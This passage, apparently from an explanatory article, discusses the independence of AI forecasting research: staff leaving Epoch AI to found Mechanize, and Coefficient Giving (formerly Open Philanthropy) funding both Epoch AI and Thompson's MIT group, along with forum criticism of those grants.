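Trust also depends on where researchers go next. In 2025 Besiroglu and two colleagues left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work. In *casebash's Shortform*, casebash called the move "a massive burning of the commons", arguing that forecasting and testing groups should be able to hire people without fearing that those hires will use what they learn to speed up AI. Universities are no better protected, since their researchers also leave for AI companies.

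### The same donor on both sides

A university partner does not necessarily bring independent funding. Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI's main funder, has also paid for much of Thompson's research at MIT. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it recommended $13.3 million for this work in 2022 and $2.9 million in 2023. *Massachusetts Institute of Technology AI Trends and Impacts Research (2025)* reports a further $3.6 million, and a smaller grant in 2020 brings the total to about $20.3 million.

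Some effective altruists thought this was too much. defun (2024), in *Thoughts on this $16.7M "AI safety" grant?*, had read most of the group's research and could not see why it was a good use of the money. In the replies, someone with ties to FutureTech answered that the grants were for modelling trends in AI and computing, not for AI safety. Another reader defended Thompson's work by pointing to his papers with Epoch AI. The critics then noted that Epoch AI itself had received only $9.1 million from the same donor.

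At that point the donor had recommended nearly twice as much money for the MIT group as for Epoch AI, so it evidently saw value in academic work. The comparison is rough, because a university laboratory has different costs and Thompson's grants also paid for new staff. Epoch AI's grants have since grown to more than twice the MIT total, so a group can also attract this money without a university's backing.

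Transformer published a warning that such a small circle of donors and researchers could mistake its shared opinions for facts, even though Transformer's own main funder, as it discloses, is Coefficient Giving. Thompson's group also retested an estimate that he and Epoch AI's staff had published together, despite the groups' shared funding.
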